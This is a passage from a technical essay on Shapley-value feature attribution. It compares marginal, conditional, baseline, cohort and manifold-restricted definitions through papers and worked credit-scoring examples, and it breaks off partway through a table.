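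Janzing and colleagues therefore argue that Lundberg and Lee were wrong to define SHAP values by conditional expectations but right to compute marginal ones. The argument was meant to stop other researchers from "improving" SHAP by estimating the conditional expectations more accurately, as some had begun to do.

The causation at issue here is between the model's inputs and its output, not between features in the world. If a model predicts a disease from a symptom, the symptom field causes the prediction, even though the disease causes the symptom in the patient. Applying the formula for the intervention doesn't require knowing how the real features affect each other, which is a practical advantage because a bank, for example, rarely knows this. In *Asymmetric Shapley values*, Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019) instead want an attribution that reflects causal structure in the data.

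The argument is convincing if dropping a feature means intervening on an input field. But it is also sensible to ask what an applicant's income alone reveals about the likely score, and the answer to that question is a conditional expectation. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, argues against this use of conditional expectations. He shows that with two features, conditional Shapley values are the average of two causal attributions, one that assumes $x_1$ drives $x_2$ and one that assumes the reverse. He concludes that the conditional approach mistakes correlation for causation. The algebra is right, but the two causal attributions are just the attributions from the two feature orders that Shapley's formula averages. A conditional average is a causal claim only if the reader interprets it as the effect of an intervention, and defenders of the conditional approach need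 not interpret it that way.

Janzing and colleagues also offer numerical evidence, but it adds little. They ran both rules on linear models, first with simulated normal data and then with smartphone motion data, where each of 1,000 runs used three randomly chosen features to predict a fourth. Marginal values came much closer to the "true" contribution of each feature. But they defined that contribution as the feature's weight times its distance from the mean, which is exactly the marginal Shapley value of a linear model, so the marginal rule could be wrong only through sampling error.

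### Baseline Shapley

Sundararajan and Najmi reach a similar position from axioms. They call the single-baseline rule Baseline Shapley. They want axioms that apply to the model's function, not just to the game built from it. Besides efficiency, linearity, symmetry and the unused-feature axiom, they require affine scale invariance, so that credit doesn't depend on the features' units, and demand monotonicity. Demand monotonicity means that if the model's output never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature in the explained input must not lower its credit. Subject to technical conditions, Baseline Shapley is the only method that satisfies all of these axioms.

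The proof borrows a theorem from economics about dividing the cost of a shared service. In that setting, the baseline is zero, all demands are non-negative, and cost never falls as demand grows. Sundararajan and Najmi turn any attribution problem into this form in two steps:

- They shift each feature so that its baseline becomes zero, and flip its sign if the explained value would otherwise be negative. Affine scale invariance guarantees that this changes no credits.
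- They add a linear function steep enough to make the model non-decreasing in every feature. The original model is then the difference of two non-decreasing functions, and by linearity its credits are the difference of theirs.

The economic theorem fixes the credits for both functions, and so for the model.

This uniqueness result is stronger than Shapley's original because it covers the step from model to game, but it still depends on the axioms. Replacing demand monotonicity with proportionality leaves Integrated Gradients as the only method. Proportionality says that when a model depends only on the sum of its inputs and the baseline is zero, credits must be proportional to the inputs. Take $(x_1+x_2)^3$ at the point (5, 1) with baseline (0, 0), where the output is 216. Integrated Gradients splits it 180 to 36, in the ratio 5 to 1. Under Baseline Shapley, $x_1$ adds 125 if it comes first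 and 215 if it comes second, so it gets the average, 170, and $x_2$ gets 46.

The two methods also leave the data manifold in different ways. With a black image as baseline, Integrated Gradients evaluates a photo classifier on darkened versions of the photograph, while Baseline Shapley evaluates it on versions with some pixels blacked out. Sundararajan and Najmi concede that the blacked-out versions are less realistic than the darkened ones.

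Neither set of axioms says which baseline to use, and the choice matters a great deal. Take the scoring model again, which gives 40 points with neither a job nor a home, 60 with the job, 50 with the home and 90 with both, and explain an applicant who has both:

| Baseline applicant | Share of applicants | Credit to job | Credit to home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40% | 30 | 20 |
| Job only | 10% | 0 | 30 |
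| Home only | 10% | 40 | 0 |
| Both | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted average | | 16 | 11 |

A feature gets zero credit whenever the baseline has the same value as the applicant, which Sundararajan and Najmi regard as useful. A bank could choose a baseline of the same age as a rejected loan applicant, to confine the explanation to things the applicant can change, such as getting a diploma. However, someone must choose the baseline, and the reader must keep it in mind when interpreting the numbers.

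When there is no obvious baseline, one can average over the whole dataset, which gives the marginal Shapley values in the last row. Averaging preserves linearity, the unused-feature axiom and demand monotonicity, but can break symmetry. Suppose the model is $x_1+x_2$, where each feature is independently 1 or 2, and we want to explain the input (2, 2). If $x_1$ is 2 for 90% of records and $x_2$ is 2 for only 10%, the credits are 0.1 and 0.9, although the model is symmetric in the two features. Janzing and colleagues find this reasonable, since the rarer value does more to explain why the output is above average.

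### Recovering additive models

A further attraction of marginal Shapley values is that they return the right answer for a class of models whose workings anyone can read. A generalized additive model has the form

$$f(x)=\beta_0+g_1(x_1)+g_2(x_2)+\dots+g_n(x_n),$$

where each component $g_i$ is a curve or step function of one feature. When feature $i$ is missing, the marginal rule replaces $g_i(x_i)$ with its average over the data. When it joins a coalition, the value changes by $g_i(x_i)-\mathbb{E}[g_i(X_i)]$, whatever the coalition already contains. The average over all orders is therefore the same amount:

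$$\phi_i=g_i(x_i)-\mathbb{E}[g_i(X_i)].$$

Plotting a feature's credit against its value for many records thus reproduces that feature's component, shifted by a constant. The same result follows from the axioms without the formula. Each component uses only one feature, so the unused-feature axiom and efficiency assign all of the component's credit to that feature. Linearity then adds up the credits from the separate components.

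Suppose a bank scores applicants by starting at 60 and subtracting 0, 4 or 20 points for low, medium or high use of their credit limit, and 10 points for a missed payment. Half of all applicants have low use and no missed payment. Another 15% have medium use and no missed payment, and 10% have medium use and a missed payment. The remaining applicants have high use, 5% without a missed payment and 20% with one. The average score is 51.

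| Credit use, missed payment | Score | Marginal credit: use | Marginal credit: payments | Conditional credit: use | Conditional credit: payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, no | 60 | +6 | +3 | +5.6 | +3.4 |
| Medium, no | 56 | +2 | +3 | −0.4 | +5.4 |
| Medium, yes | 46 | +2 | −7 | +5.8 | −10.8 |
| High, no | 40 | −14 | +3 | −18.4 | +7.4 |
| High, yes | 30 | −14 | −7 | −12.2 | −8.8 |

The marginal credits for the three levels of credit use are +6, +2 and −14, whatever the payment record. The gaps between them, 4 and 16 points, match those in the model. The conditional credit for medium use changes sign with the payment record, even though the model subtracts 4 points in both cases. Anyone who knows the scoring rule would say the marginal columns describe it correctly.

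The guarantee does not hold when features interact, because what a feature adds then depends on which others are present. It also applies only to the model as fitted. If two columns are exact copies, many pairs of components produce the same scores, and marginal values recover whichever pair training happened to produce.

### Outputs that training did not constrain

Nobody in the example has both low credit use and a missed payment, but the marginal rule still evaluates the model on that combination because it fills in "missed payment" for 30% of the replacement records. The additive model returns 50 points there. Suppose another model returns 0 for that combination but gives the same scores as the additive model to all five kinds of real applicant. For the applicant in the first row, the marginal credit for low credit use then falls from +6 to −1.5 and the credit for payments rises from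 +3 to +10.5, even though no applicant's score has changed.

The main objection to off-manifold attribution is that it evaluates the model on impossible combinations of features, and real datasets give rise to many of them. Frye, Rowat and Feige trained a neural network on US census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The records include marital status and household relationship. When the coalition contains "never married", the marginal rule can fill in "husband" as the relationship. Rozenfeld gives the example of a driver's licence held by someone under 16. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) mentions retired children and people who finished high school before they were born.

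In the census experiment, average off-manifold credit was higher for marital status than for relationship, while on-manifold credits were equal for the two. A defender of the marginal rule would say that the rule has detected which column the network uses. But some of the difference could come from arbitrary outputs for never-married husbands, and the credits alone can't separate the two explanations.

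Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, studied how such outputs distort permutation importance, a related method that shuffles one column of the data, runs the model on the altered records and measures how much the error grows. This gives one score per feature for the whole dataset, not a Shapley value for one output. But as in the marginal rule, each record receives a value from another record, chosen without regard to the receiving record's other entries.

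They simulated data from a known formula,

$$y=x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4+x_5+0\,x_6+0.5x_7+0.8x_8+1.2x_9+1.5x_{10}+\text{noise},$$

with every feature uniform between 0 and 1. All features were independent except $x_1$ and $x_2$, whose correlation the experimenters could set. In each of 50 simulations, they drew 2,000 records and fitted a linear model, a small neural network and a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. With independent features, all three models led to the ranking that the coefficients imply. At a correlation of 0.9, the forest and the network ranked $x_1$ and $x_2$ above $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$, which have the same coefficient, and often above $x_9$, which has a larger one. The linear model still gave the right order.

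A second set of simulations used lower coefficients of 0.8 for $x_1$ and $x_2$ and sample sizes from 100 to 5,000. At low correlations, the error disappeared in larger samples. At high correlations, the average rank of the two features, counting up from the least important, improved but never fell below 5, although the coefficients imply a rank of 4.

A simpler simulation shows the cause. Let $y$ be $x_1$ plus a little noise, so that $x_2$ is irrelevant, and let the two features have a correlation of 0.9. The data lie along the diagonal of the unit square, but shuffling a column spreads the records over the whole square. A decision tree divides the square into rectangles and predicts the average response in each. The corner where $x_1$ is high and $x_2$ is low contains almost no data, so the rectangle covering it extends to the diagonal. In some trees it includes points where both features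 are low, and in others points where both are high. The forest averages these trees' predictions, so it predicts a middling response where the true response is high. Lowering $x_2$ alone therefore lowers the forest's prediction, which makes $x_2$ appear important.

Neural networks fail differently. The predictions of 100 networks trained on such data agreed near the diagonal but varied widely away from it. A feature then looks important because the outputs fluctuate where training did not constrain them.

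Hooker and colleagues stress that large errors occur only when features are correlated and the model is flexible. For a linear model, permutation importance is proportional to the squared weight times the feature's variance, regardless of correlations. Extrapolation also does little harm in additive models, because their form ties the output for an unseen combination of features to outputs for seen ones. Marginal values do best on additive models for the same reason, which limits what their success there can prove.

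The distortion also affects practical choices. In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, the first version of the study, Hooker and Mentch (2019) ranked 14 features of a forest that predicts hourly bicycle rentals. Temperature looked important under permutation, but quite unimportant when they shuffled the column and trained a new forest before measuring the loss of accuracy. An analyst who used the first ranking to choose features might have kept temperature and dropped the year.

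Retraining and conditional sampling avoid the empty regions, but they measure something else. In a linear model, both score a feature in proportion to the part of its variance that the other features can't predict. For two normally distributed features with a correlation of 0.9, that part is 19% of the variance. For exact copies it is zero, so both copies look useless even if the prediction depends entirely on them. Hooker and Mentch recommend removing or shuffling such pairs together.

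Hooker and colleagues say some implementations of Shapley values share the flaw, and Borgonovo and colleagues extend the criticism to SHAP in general. Their remedy for permutation importance is to transform each column to a normal distribution, then shuffle only the part of a feature that the other features don't predict.

### When behaviour off the data matters

Defenders reply that a model's outputs for unusual inputs are part of its behaviour too. Hooker and colleagues concede part of this. They use a fitted model to learn about the process behind the data, and they distinguish that aim from a "model audit", which takes the model as fixed and summarises its behaviour. In an audit, the forest's dependence on $x_2$ is not an error, because the forest does change its prediction when someone lowers $x_2$ alone.

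Such a change can happen after deployment. In the example with two copies of a credit score, if the feed for the second column fails, an applicant with a score of 1 arrives as (1, 0). The model $x_1$ still returns 1, but $x_2$ returns 0 and $3x_1-2x_2$ returns 3. The marginal credits at (1, 1) would have shown the bank which column each model relies on, while the conditional credits are identical for all three models. False entries on an application form can have the same effect, as can a new market where the old correlation doesn't hold.

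Rozenfeld goes further and calls extrapolation a practical problem, caused by sparse data or models that extrapolate badly, rather than a flaw in the theory of marginal values. He says remedies exist, at least in part, but leaves them to later work. Separating practice from theory helps the bank only if it can obtain a model with sensible outputs in the regions without applicants. If the data lie exactly on a manifold, the bank can't use records of real applicants to determine which outputs are sensible off it.

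The strength of the reply depends on the combination of inputs and on the purpose. Someone with low credit use and a missed payment could easily turn up next year. A never-married husband could reach the network only through a data-entry error, so the bank learns very little from its output for him. The marginal rule ignores this difference and weights a combination by how often its parts occur separately in today's data. Those weights don't forecast any particular shift. An engineer worried about a failing feed would learn more by simulating that failure.

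The reply is weaker still for a rejected applicant, who asks why this application got this score. If a credit depends on how the model responds to impossible applicants, it could change at the next retraining while the score stays the same. The bank can check for this by training several models and comparing their credits. In the simulations, that check would reveal the problem in the neural networks, because their outputs off the diagonal varied from run to run. It would probably miss the problem in the forests, where $x_2$ gets credit because trees extend their rectangles into regions without data, and retraining a forest repeats the error.

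## The case for explaining the model only where data lie (on-manifold)

Defenders of on-manifold attribution argue that an explanation of a real decision should not depend on the model's output for inputs outside the support of the data. A bank, for example, runs its model on applicants, all of whom lie in the support. No loan depends on the model's output for a never-married husband, and no training or test record constrained that output. Defenders therefore keep the on-manifold requirement and give up the unused-feature axiom as applied to the model's function.

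Mase, Owen and Seiler (2022) argue in *Variable importance without impossible data* that users cannot trust an explanation that relies on a defendant with both the lowest age and the longest arrest record in the data, or on a patient whose systolic blood pressure is below the diastolic. They also cite an attack by Slack and colleagues on SHAP and LIME, in which a model that treats real people unfairly can pass as fair because it behaves well on the artificial inputs that these methods create.

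Frye and colleagues call the use of such inputs a garbage-in-garbage-out problem. They also reject the defence that marginal values at least show how the model's formula uses each feature. Someone studying the formula would vary the inputs systematically, whereas splicing random records together tests a complex network at arbitrary points.

### Equal credit for models that agree on the data

The conditional rule meets the on-manifold requirement because it averages the model's output only over inputs that can occur. In the two-copies example, whichever feature comes first fixes the other's value and adds the full 1/2, so each feature gets 1/4 under every model that gives the same outputs on the data.

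This also holds for non-linear models. A model that returns a million whenever $x_1$ is larger than $x_2$, and $x_2$ otherwise, gives every real applicant the correct score. Its conditional credits are 1/4 and 1/4, while its marginal credits are about +500,000 and −500,000.

### Four ways to fill in missing features

Computing $v$ is difficult because it requires the distribution of the missing features given the known ones for every coalition. In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) kept the regression step of Kernel SHAP and replaced only the way it fills in missing features, for which they proposed four methods.

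The Gaussian method assumes that the features follow a joint normal distribution, with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ estimated from the training data. Given $x_S$, the missing features are then also normal, with mean

$$\mu_{\bar S}+\Sigma_{\bar S S}\,\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\,(x_S-\mu_S)$$

and a covariance matrix that $\Sigma$ also determines. For two standardised features with correlation $\rho$, the missing one has mean $\rho x_1$ and variance $1-\rho^2$. The method draws samples from this distribution, runs the model on them and averages the outputs. It needs the inverse of $\Sigma_{SS}$, which doesn't exist if $S$ contains two exact copies.

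The copula method handles features that are not individually normal. It converts each feature's values to a normal scale according to their rank in the data, samples as before, and converts the samples back.

For data that are far from normal even after this conversion, Aas and colleagues developed an empirical method that borrows the missing entries from similar records:

1. Measure how far each training record is from the explained input on the known features alone, using the distance $D=\sqrt{(x_S-x^i_S)^{\top}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}(x_S-x^i_S)/|S|}$.
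2. Give the record the weight $\exp(-D^2/2\sigma^2)$, where the bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
3. Keep the records with the largest weights, for example enough to cover 90% of the total weight.
4. Combine the known features of the explained input with the missing ones from each of these records, run the model, and take the weighted average.

With a small $\sigma$, the estimate relies on a few close records and is noisy. A very large $\sigma$ weights all records equally, which gives the original Kernel SHAP. Aas and colleagues choose $\sigma$ with a statistical criterion that balances fit against flexibility, or fix it at 0.1. The empirical method worked well when few features were known but poorly when many were, because close matches become rare. Their fourth method therefore uses it for coalitions of up to three features and one of the other two methods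 for larger coalitions.

Step 4 still splices records, although the records are similar. In the two-copies example with $\sigma=0.1$ and all records kept, the borrowed value is about 0.023 below 1 on average. For the model $3x_1-2x_2$, this gives credits of about 0.31 and 0.19. These are much closer to 1/4 each than the marginal credits of 1.5 and −1 are, but they still depend on the model's outputs off the diagonal.

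Aas and colleagues tested their methods on simulated data with three features, for which they could compute exact conditional Shapley values by numerical integration. They fitted models to 2,000 records at a time and explained 1,000 predictions in total. With normally distributed features and a linear model, all the new methods were more accurate than Kernel SHAP once the correlation between features exceeded 0.05. Accuracy here meant closeness to the conditional Shapley values, so the result concerns only estimation. Marginal values could not have scored best in this test, just as conditional values could not have scored best in the test by Janzing and colleagues. Mase and colleagues say that no such test can settle which definition is right, because attribution has no known true answers to compare against.

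### Learning to impute, or learning the value function

Frye and colleagues wanted methods that would scale to more complex data, and trained neural networks for the purpose. Their first method uses a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses a record into a distribution over a few hidden numbers $z$, and a decoder turns $z$ back into a record. It works as follows:

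1. Train the encoder and decoder on the data, with a penalty that keeps the hidden numbers close to a standard normal distribution.
2. At the same time, train a second encoder that sees only the features in $S$, with a placeholder of −1 for the others. Its distribution over $z$ should match the one that the first encoder produces from the complete record.
3. To estimate $v(S)$, pass the known features through the second encoder, draw values of $z$, decode them into complete records, and average the model's outputs for those records.

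Their second method trains one network $g$, called a surrogate, to predict $v(S)$ directly. During training, it receives a record with a random coalition of features visible and the rest masked, and must predict the output that the original model gives for the complete record. The loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\,\big|f(x)-g(x_S)\big|^2 .$$

The conditional mean minimises squared error, so a perfectly trained surrogate $g$ returns exactly $\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S]$. Shapley's formula then uses the surrogate's output $g(x_S)$ as the coalition's value.

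The same squared error, computed on new data, can compare any two estimates of $v$ without knowing the truth. It can't reach zero, because part of a record doesn't fully determine the output. Frye and colleagues report these errors:

| Dataset | Marginal splicing | Autoencoder | Surrogate | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 | 0.0436 |
| Abalone | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 | unknown |
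| Census income | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 | unknown |
| MNIST digits | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 | unknown |

The surrogate was more accurate on all four datasets and needed about a tenth as many model evaluations. It also satisfies the on-manifold requirement more strictly, since it is trained only on the model's outputs for real records. Mase and colleagues point out that the autoencoder can decode $z$ into a record that could not occur, so its estimates depend on how well it has learned the data. But the surrogate has to be trained separately for each model, while one autoencoder works for every model that uses the same data.

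### Frye and colleagues' experiments

Their census experiment tests whether a developer can hide a model's dependence on a sensitive attribute. They trained a network on 13 features from about 49,000 records of the 1994 US census to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, with 85% accuracy. They then trained it further with a penalty on any change in output from flipping only the entry for sex. The altered network had the same accuracy and made the same prediction as the original for more than 98.5% of the data. Its average marginal credit for sex fell to zero, but the conditional credits were similar for both networks.

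Frye and colleagues interpret this as concealment, since the two networks treat real people almost identically. A defender of marginal values could answer that the altered network does ignore the sex column, and that its marginal credit correctly reflects this. Both descriptions are accurate, but it makes little difference to a woman whom the model classifies as a low earner whether the network read her sex from the sex column or inferred it from "wife" in the relationship column.

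In a second experiment, Frye and colleagues could check both Shapley rules against a correct answer that depended on neither. They generated 10,000 records with 20 features each. In 99% of records, every feature was a noisy copy of one hidden bit. The other 1% were outliers, in which the first five features were noisy copies of the opposite bit. They trained an isolation forest, an outlier detector made of random decision trees, and it identified every outlier. A correct explanation of an outlier should give the five largest credits to the first five features. Marginal values failed this test for a quarter of outliers at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest. Conditional values failed far less often at every noise level.

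Splicing caused the errors. If the explained record has 1 for most features and the replacement record has 0, the mixture is inconsistent and looks like an outlier, even when the coalition contains none of the five odd features. The marginal rule is supposed to find which features make a record an outlier, but it creates outliers itself. This is better evidence than the simulations by Aas and colleagues, although it applies most directly to models that detect unusual combinations.

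If a model predicts the true probability of an outcome $y$ for every input, averaging its outputs over the missing features gives $v(S)=p(y\mid x_S)$, the best prediction possible from the known features alone. A feature's credit is then its average contribution to predicting the outcome. In the drug-use experiment, Frye and colleagues trained a random forest to predict whether someone had used LSD from ten yes-or-no entries about other drugs. They also trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of these entries and computed how much accuracy each entry added on average. These gains agreed with the average conditional credits of the original forest. So conditional values can show, without retraining, which features predict an outcome, but for an accurate model they describe the data as much as the model.

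The marginal rule can also produce misleading average credits. Frye and colleagues average each feature's credit for the probability that the model assigns to the correct label, so the average represents that feature's share of the model's accuracy. In their example, a model predicts mortality from disease severity and treatment intensity. Sicker patients get more treatment and die more often, but among equally sick patients treatment slightly lowers mortality. The marginal rule gives too much weight to mild cases with intense treatment, and treatment gets a negative average, as if it made the model less accurate.

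The same happened with real data on abalone, a kind of sea snail. A network predicted whether an animal was older than the median age, using eight physical measurements that included four weights and three lengths, all tightly correlated. One measurement had a large negative average attribution under the marginal rule, even though all the conditional averages were positive.

The image experiment used MNIST digits and a network with 98% accuracy. Conditional heatmaps concentrated on the pen strokes and a few informative gaps between them, while marginal heatmaps were fainter and spread over the whole area of the digit. Frye and colleagues traced the difference to coalition size. Under the marginal rule, pixels added much to the output only once nearly all the others were included, because smaller coalitions produced unrecognisable mixtures of two digits. Under the conditional rule, far fewer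 pixels were enough, as one would expect if the images have few degrees of freedom. However, the researchers judged the heatmaps by eye. A pixel on a stroke can get conditional credit because it reveals the rest of the stroke, so a heatmap that shows the digit clearly doesn't prove that the network relies on the highlighted pixels.

### Cohort Shapley

Mase and colleagues avoid artificial inputs altogether. Their method, cohort Shapley, asks the user to define for each feature when two values count as similar, for instance when they differ by less than some tolerance. The value of a coalition is the average output over all records that are similar to the explained one on every feature in the coalition:

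$$v(S)=\text{average of } f(x^i)\text{ over records } i \text{ similar to } x \text{ on all of } S .$$

With no features known, the cohort is the whole dataset. Each added feature can only shrink it.

In the two-copies example with a tolerance of 0.1, knowing either feature narrows the cohort to applicants with scores between 0.9 and 1, whose average is 0.95. Each feature gets a credit of 0.225, and every model that makes the same predictions on the data gives the same result. The credits sum to 0.45 rather than 0.5 because even the smallest cohort includes some applicants with lower scores.

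A small example from Mase and colleagues shows how a feature that the model ignores can receive credit. The model is $x_1-2x_2$, with three binary features, and the record to explain is (0, 0, 0). If all eight combinations are equally common, the third feature gets zero credit. Now suppose that (1, 1, 0) is impossible and the other seven are equally common. Learning that $x_3=0$ then raises the average output from −3/7 to −1/3, because $x_1$ and $x_2$ can no longer both be 1, which rules out an output of −1. Shapley's formula therefore gives the third feature a credit of 2/63, or about 0.03.

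Cohort Shapley needs only a table of records and predictions, so Mase and colleagues could apply it without access to the model to COMPAS, a proprietary program that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. The method can credit race for part of a prediction even though race was not among the program's inputs. It can also explain a prediction's error, which lets an analyst look for groups whose risk the program overestimates. *Cohort Shapley value for algorithmic fairness* (2021) uses the additivity axiom to combine individual credits into a figure for the whole dataset or for one group of defendants.

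The method requires the user to choose what counts as similar, and exact computation takes exponentially longer as features are added. But the user doesn't have to decide where the data's support ends, which Mase and colleagues say no existing method can do reliably.

### Estimation in 2026

Regression has become the main alternative to sampling. Like the surrogate, the regressions predict the model's output from the known features, but each coalition needs its own. This tends to be more accurate but much slower, since eight features require 254 regressions.

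*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) avoids most of the training computation by using TabPFN, a network already pre-trained on more than 100 million synthetic tables. TabPFN takes a table of labeled examples together with new rows and predicts the new rows' labels in one pass. For each coalition $S$, Olsen and Christensen give it the columns in $S$, with the explained model's outputs as labels.

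A comparison of TabPFN with earlier methods used five real datasets and Frye and colleagues' squared error. On the abalone data, which has eight features, the error was 9.14 for sampling that treated the features as independent, 1.18 for the best earlier method and 1.14 for TabPFN. TabPFN took 4 minutes and the earlier method about 12 hours, but TabPFN ran on a graphics card and the earlier method on an ordinary processor.

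Olsen and Christensen's wine-quality results don't support their claim that TabPFN is only marginally worse where it does not win. The model being explained was a random forest, whose output changes in jumps. Regression with random forests had an error of 0.071, while the TabPFN variants with separate regressions had errors between 0.129 and 0.145. Sampling as if the features were independent also had an error of 0.145. The best estimator evidently depends on the model being explained. None of the datasets had more than 14 features, because the number of coalitions doubles with each added feature.

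*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) adds confidence intervals for a feature's importance across the whole dataset, not for its credit for a single prediction. A coalition's worth is minus the mean squared difference between the model's output and the conditional average $v(S)$, so a feature is important if knowing it brings that average closer to the output. Gnasso estimates the conditional distributions on one part of the data and computes importance on another. Gnasso also splits the random draws into two independent halves, so that noise in the average doesn't inflate the squared difference.

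In simulations with 500 records and five independent features, the 95% intervals contained the true importance in 91% to 96% of runs. When two features had a correlation of 0.9, coverage for those two fell to 73% and 68%. More data didn't help, although in theory coverage should be correct in large samples. Gnasso attributes the failure to a condition of the theorem that nearly fails when features are almost collinear. The theorem also assumes that the features have a joint density, which rules out data that lie exactly on a manifold. The intervals are therefore least reliable where the choice between marginal and conditional values matters. For correlations above about 0.9, he recommends reporting one importance for the group of correlated features or estimating the uncertainty by resampling.

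### Credit for features the model ignores

The usual objection to conditional values is that they credit features the model doesn't use. Gnasso measures this in a simulation where the model is $2x_1+x_3$ and the unused feature $x_2$ has a correlation of 0.8 with $x_1$. Knowing $x_2$ removes 64% of the variance due to $2x_1$, which is 2.56 out of 4. The unused feature gets this amount in the half of all orders where it comes before $x_1$ and nothing in the other half, so its importance is 1.28. The intervals for this importance excluded zero in all 60 runs, so a "significant" conditional importance doesn't show that the model uses the feature.

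Sundararajan and Najmi worry that this could mislead fairness reviewers. Suppose a rule forbids using some feature, and the model doesn't use it. A reviewer who sees a large credit for that feature may wrongly conclude that the model does.

Credits can also have the wrong sign for features that the model does use. In another of their examples, the model is $100x+y$ and the data contain only the records (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1), equally often. At (1, 0), $y$ gets a credit of about +16. At (1, 1), the output is one point higher, but $y$ gets a credit of about −8. This happens because $y=0$ guarantees $x=1$, which adds 100 to the output, while $y=1$ leaves $x$ uncertain.

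They also claim that conditional values violate linearity, but this is because they explain each part of a sum using only the features that appear in that part. If both parts are explained using both features, the credits of the parts add up to the credits of the sum.

Defenders reply that conditional values measure how informative a feature is, not whether the model uses it. Frye and colleagues describe them as the model's dependence on the information content of each feature. On this reading, +16 for $y=0$ is correct, because someone who learns only that $y=0$ should expect a much higher output. Mase and colleagues acknowledge that crediting unused variables is controversial, but consider it essential in a case like COMPAS, where other inputs may stand in for race.

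The reply is sound, but it limits what the credits can establish. Race can receive nonzero credit whether the model uses race directly, reconstructs it from postcodes, or uses only a legitimate factor whose distribution differs between groups. A reviewer can identify the first case by changing the entry for race and checking whether the output changes. Distinguishing the other two requires knowledge about the other inputs that no value function contains.

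### Credit that shrinks with every copy

Conditional values also depend on how many times the data record the same information. Suppose the bank stores the credit score in $m$ columns. In any order, the first copy adds the full 1/2 and the rest add nothing. Each copy comes first in one out of $m$ orders, so each gets

$$\frac{1}{2m},$$

or 0.05 for $m=10$. This happens even if the model reads only one column and ignores the other nine.

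This dilution can reverse a ranking. Suppose the model also adds 0.2 times an independent feature $z$, uniform on [0, 1]. For an applicant with $z=1$, $z$ gets a credit of 0.1 however many copies of the score there are. With two copies, each gets 0.25 and ranks above $z$. With ten copies, each gets 0.05 and ranks below $z$, although the score still accounts for five times as much of the output as $z$ does.

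This also weakens the argument from concealment. A developer can't lower the conditional credit for sex by rewriting the model's formula to change only its off-manifold behaviour, but can lower it by adding columns from which one can infer sex, whether or not the model uses them.

The standard remedy, proposed by Aas and colleagues, is to group dependent features, add up their credits and report the total. This fully answers the objection for exact copies, since the ten copies together always get 1/2. With partly correlated features, someone has to decide where to draw the group boundaries, and the explanation no longer shows the credit for single features.

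### Sparse data

Sundararajan and Najmi's remaining objection concerns continuous features. As their diabetes example showed, all features get equal credit if no two patients share an exact value for any feature and the conditional averages are computed directly from the data. This is another instance of the dilution result, because in such a dataset each feature identifies the patient and so acts as a copy of every other feature.

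An obvious solution is to smooth by averaging over patients with similar values as well as identical ones. Sundararajan and Najmi tried counting values as similar if they were within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations. The two settings produced different credits, and Sundararajan and Najmi saw no clear way to choose between them. The bandwidth of Aas and colleagues and the similarity rule in cohort Shapley also require choosing how much to smooth. One can use Frye and colleagues' squared error to select the amount of smoothing that best predicts the model's outputs for held-out patients. Olsen and Christensen note that in simulations this error correlates strongly with the error in the Shapley values.

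Smoothing helps when equal credit results from having too few records. With millions of patients, many would have nearly the same blood pressure but differ in other respects, and a good estimate would reflect that. But if the data lie on a curve along which every feature steadily rises or falls, any one feature determines all the others, however many records there are. The exact conditional Shapley values then give every feature equal credit, whatever the model. The exact values for the two copies are both 1/4, so the difference between the empirical method's 0.31 and 0.19 is an estimation error.

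## Compromises between the two: restricted, density-weighted and causal Shapley values

Marginal Shapley values can depend on a model's outputs for impossible applicants, and conditional ones can credit features the model doesn't use. Several methods try to reduce both problems by changing the value function or the feature orders over which Shapley's formula averages. They can't fully satisfy efficiency, the unused-feature axiom and the on-manifold requirement together, but they can change how much each is violated. They can also use extra information, such as a causal graph, to justify giving two copies of a feature different credit.

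### Discarding inputs far from the data

ManifoldShap, which Taufiq and colleagues proposed, intervenes on features as the marginal rule does but ignores the unrealistic inputs that result. The user chooses a region $Z$ around the data, and a coalition's value is

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S),\;X\in Z\big].$$

If the intervention sets only the model's input fields, we can simply fill in the missing entries from one random record at a time, discard any combination that falls outside $Z$, and average the model's output over the rest.

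In the two-copies example, let $Z$ be the band $|x_1-x_2|\le\varepsilon$ and let the model be $x_1$. With nothing known, the average output is 1/2. With $x_1=1$ known, the output is 1 whatever the second feature is. With only $x_2=1$ known, the method draws $x_1$ at random and keeps values between $1-\varepsilon$ and 1, which average $1-\varepsilon/2$. The credits are

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\Big[\tfrac12+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\Big]=\tfrac14+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{4},\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12\Big[\tfrac12-\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\Big]=\tfrac14-\tfrac{\varepsilon}{4}.$$

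At $\varepsilon=1$, the band covers the whole square and the ManifoldShap values equal the marginal values. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks to 0, they approach the conditional values. Between these extremes, ManifoldShap partially violates two requirements, while each of the older rules completely violates one. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, the unused feature gets 0.225, and switching to the model $x_2$, which agrees with $x_1$ on all data, changes each credit by 0.05.

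The band can be thin, but it can't be the diagonal itself. The definition requires a spliced record to have a positive probability of landing in $Z$, and for an exact manifold that probability is usually zero. So some impossible inputs remain, and they are harmless only if the model is smooth near the data. For the model from the previous section, which returns a million whenever $x_1$ is larger than $x_2$, the credits are still about +500,000 and −500,000, however thin the band is.

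"Compromise" also suggests that the credits lie between the marginal and conditional ones, and they need not. Take the bank that subtracts points for credit use and missed payments, where nobody has both low use and a missed payment. Let $Z$ contain the five combinations that occur. For an applicant with low use and no missed payment, the credits are:

| Rule | Credit: use | Credit: payments |
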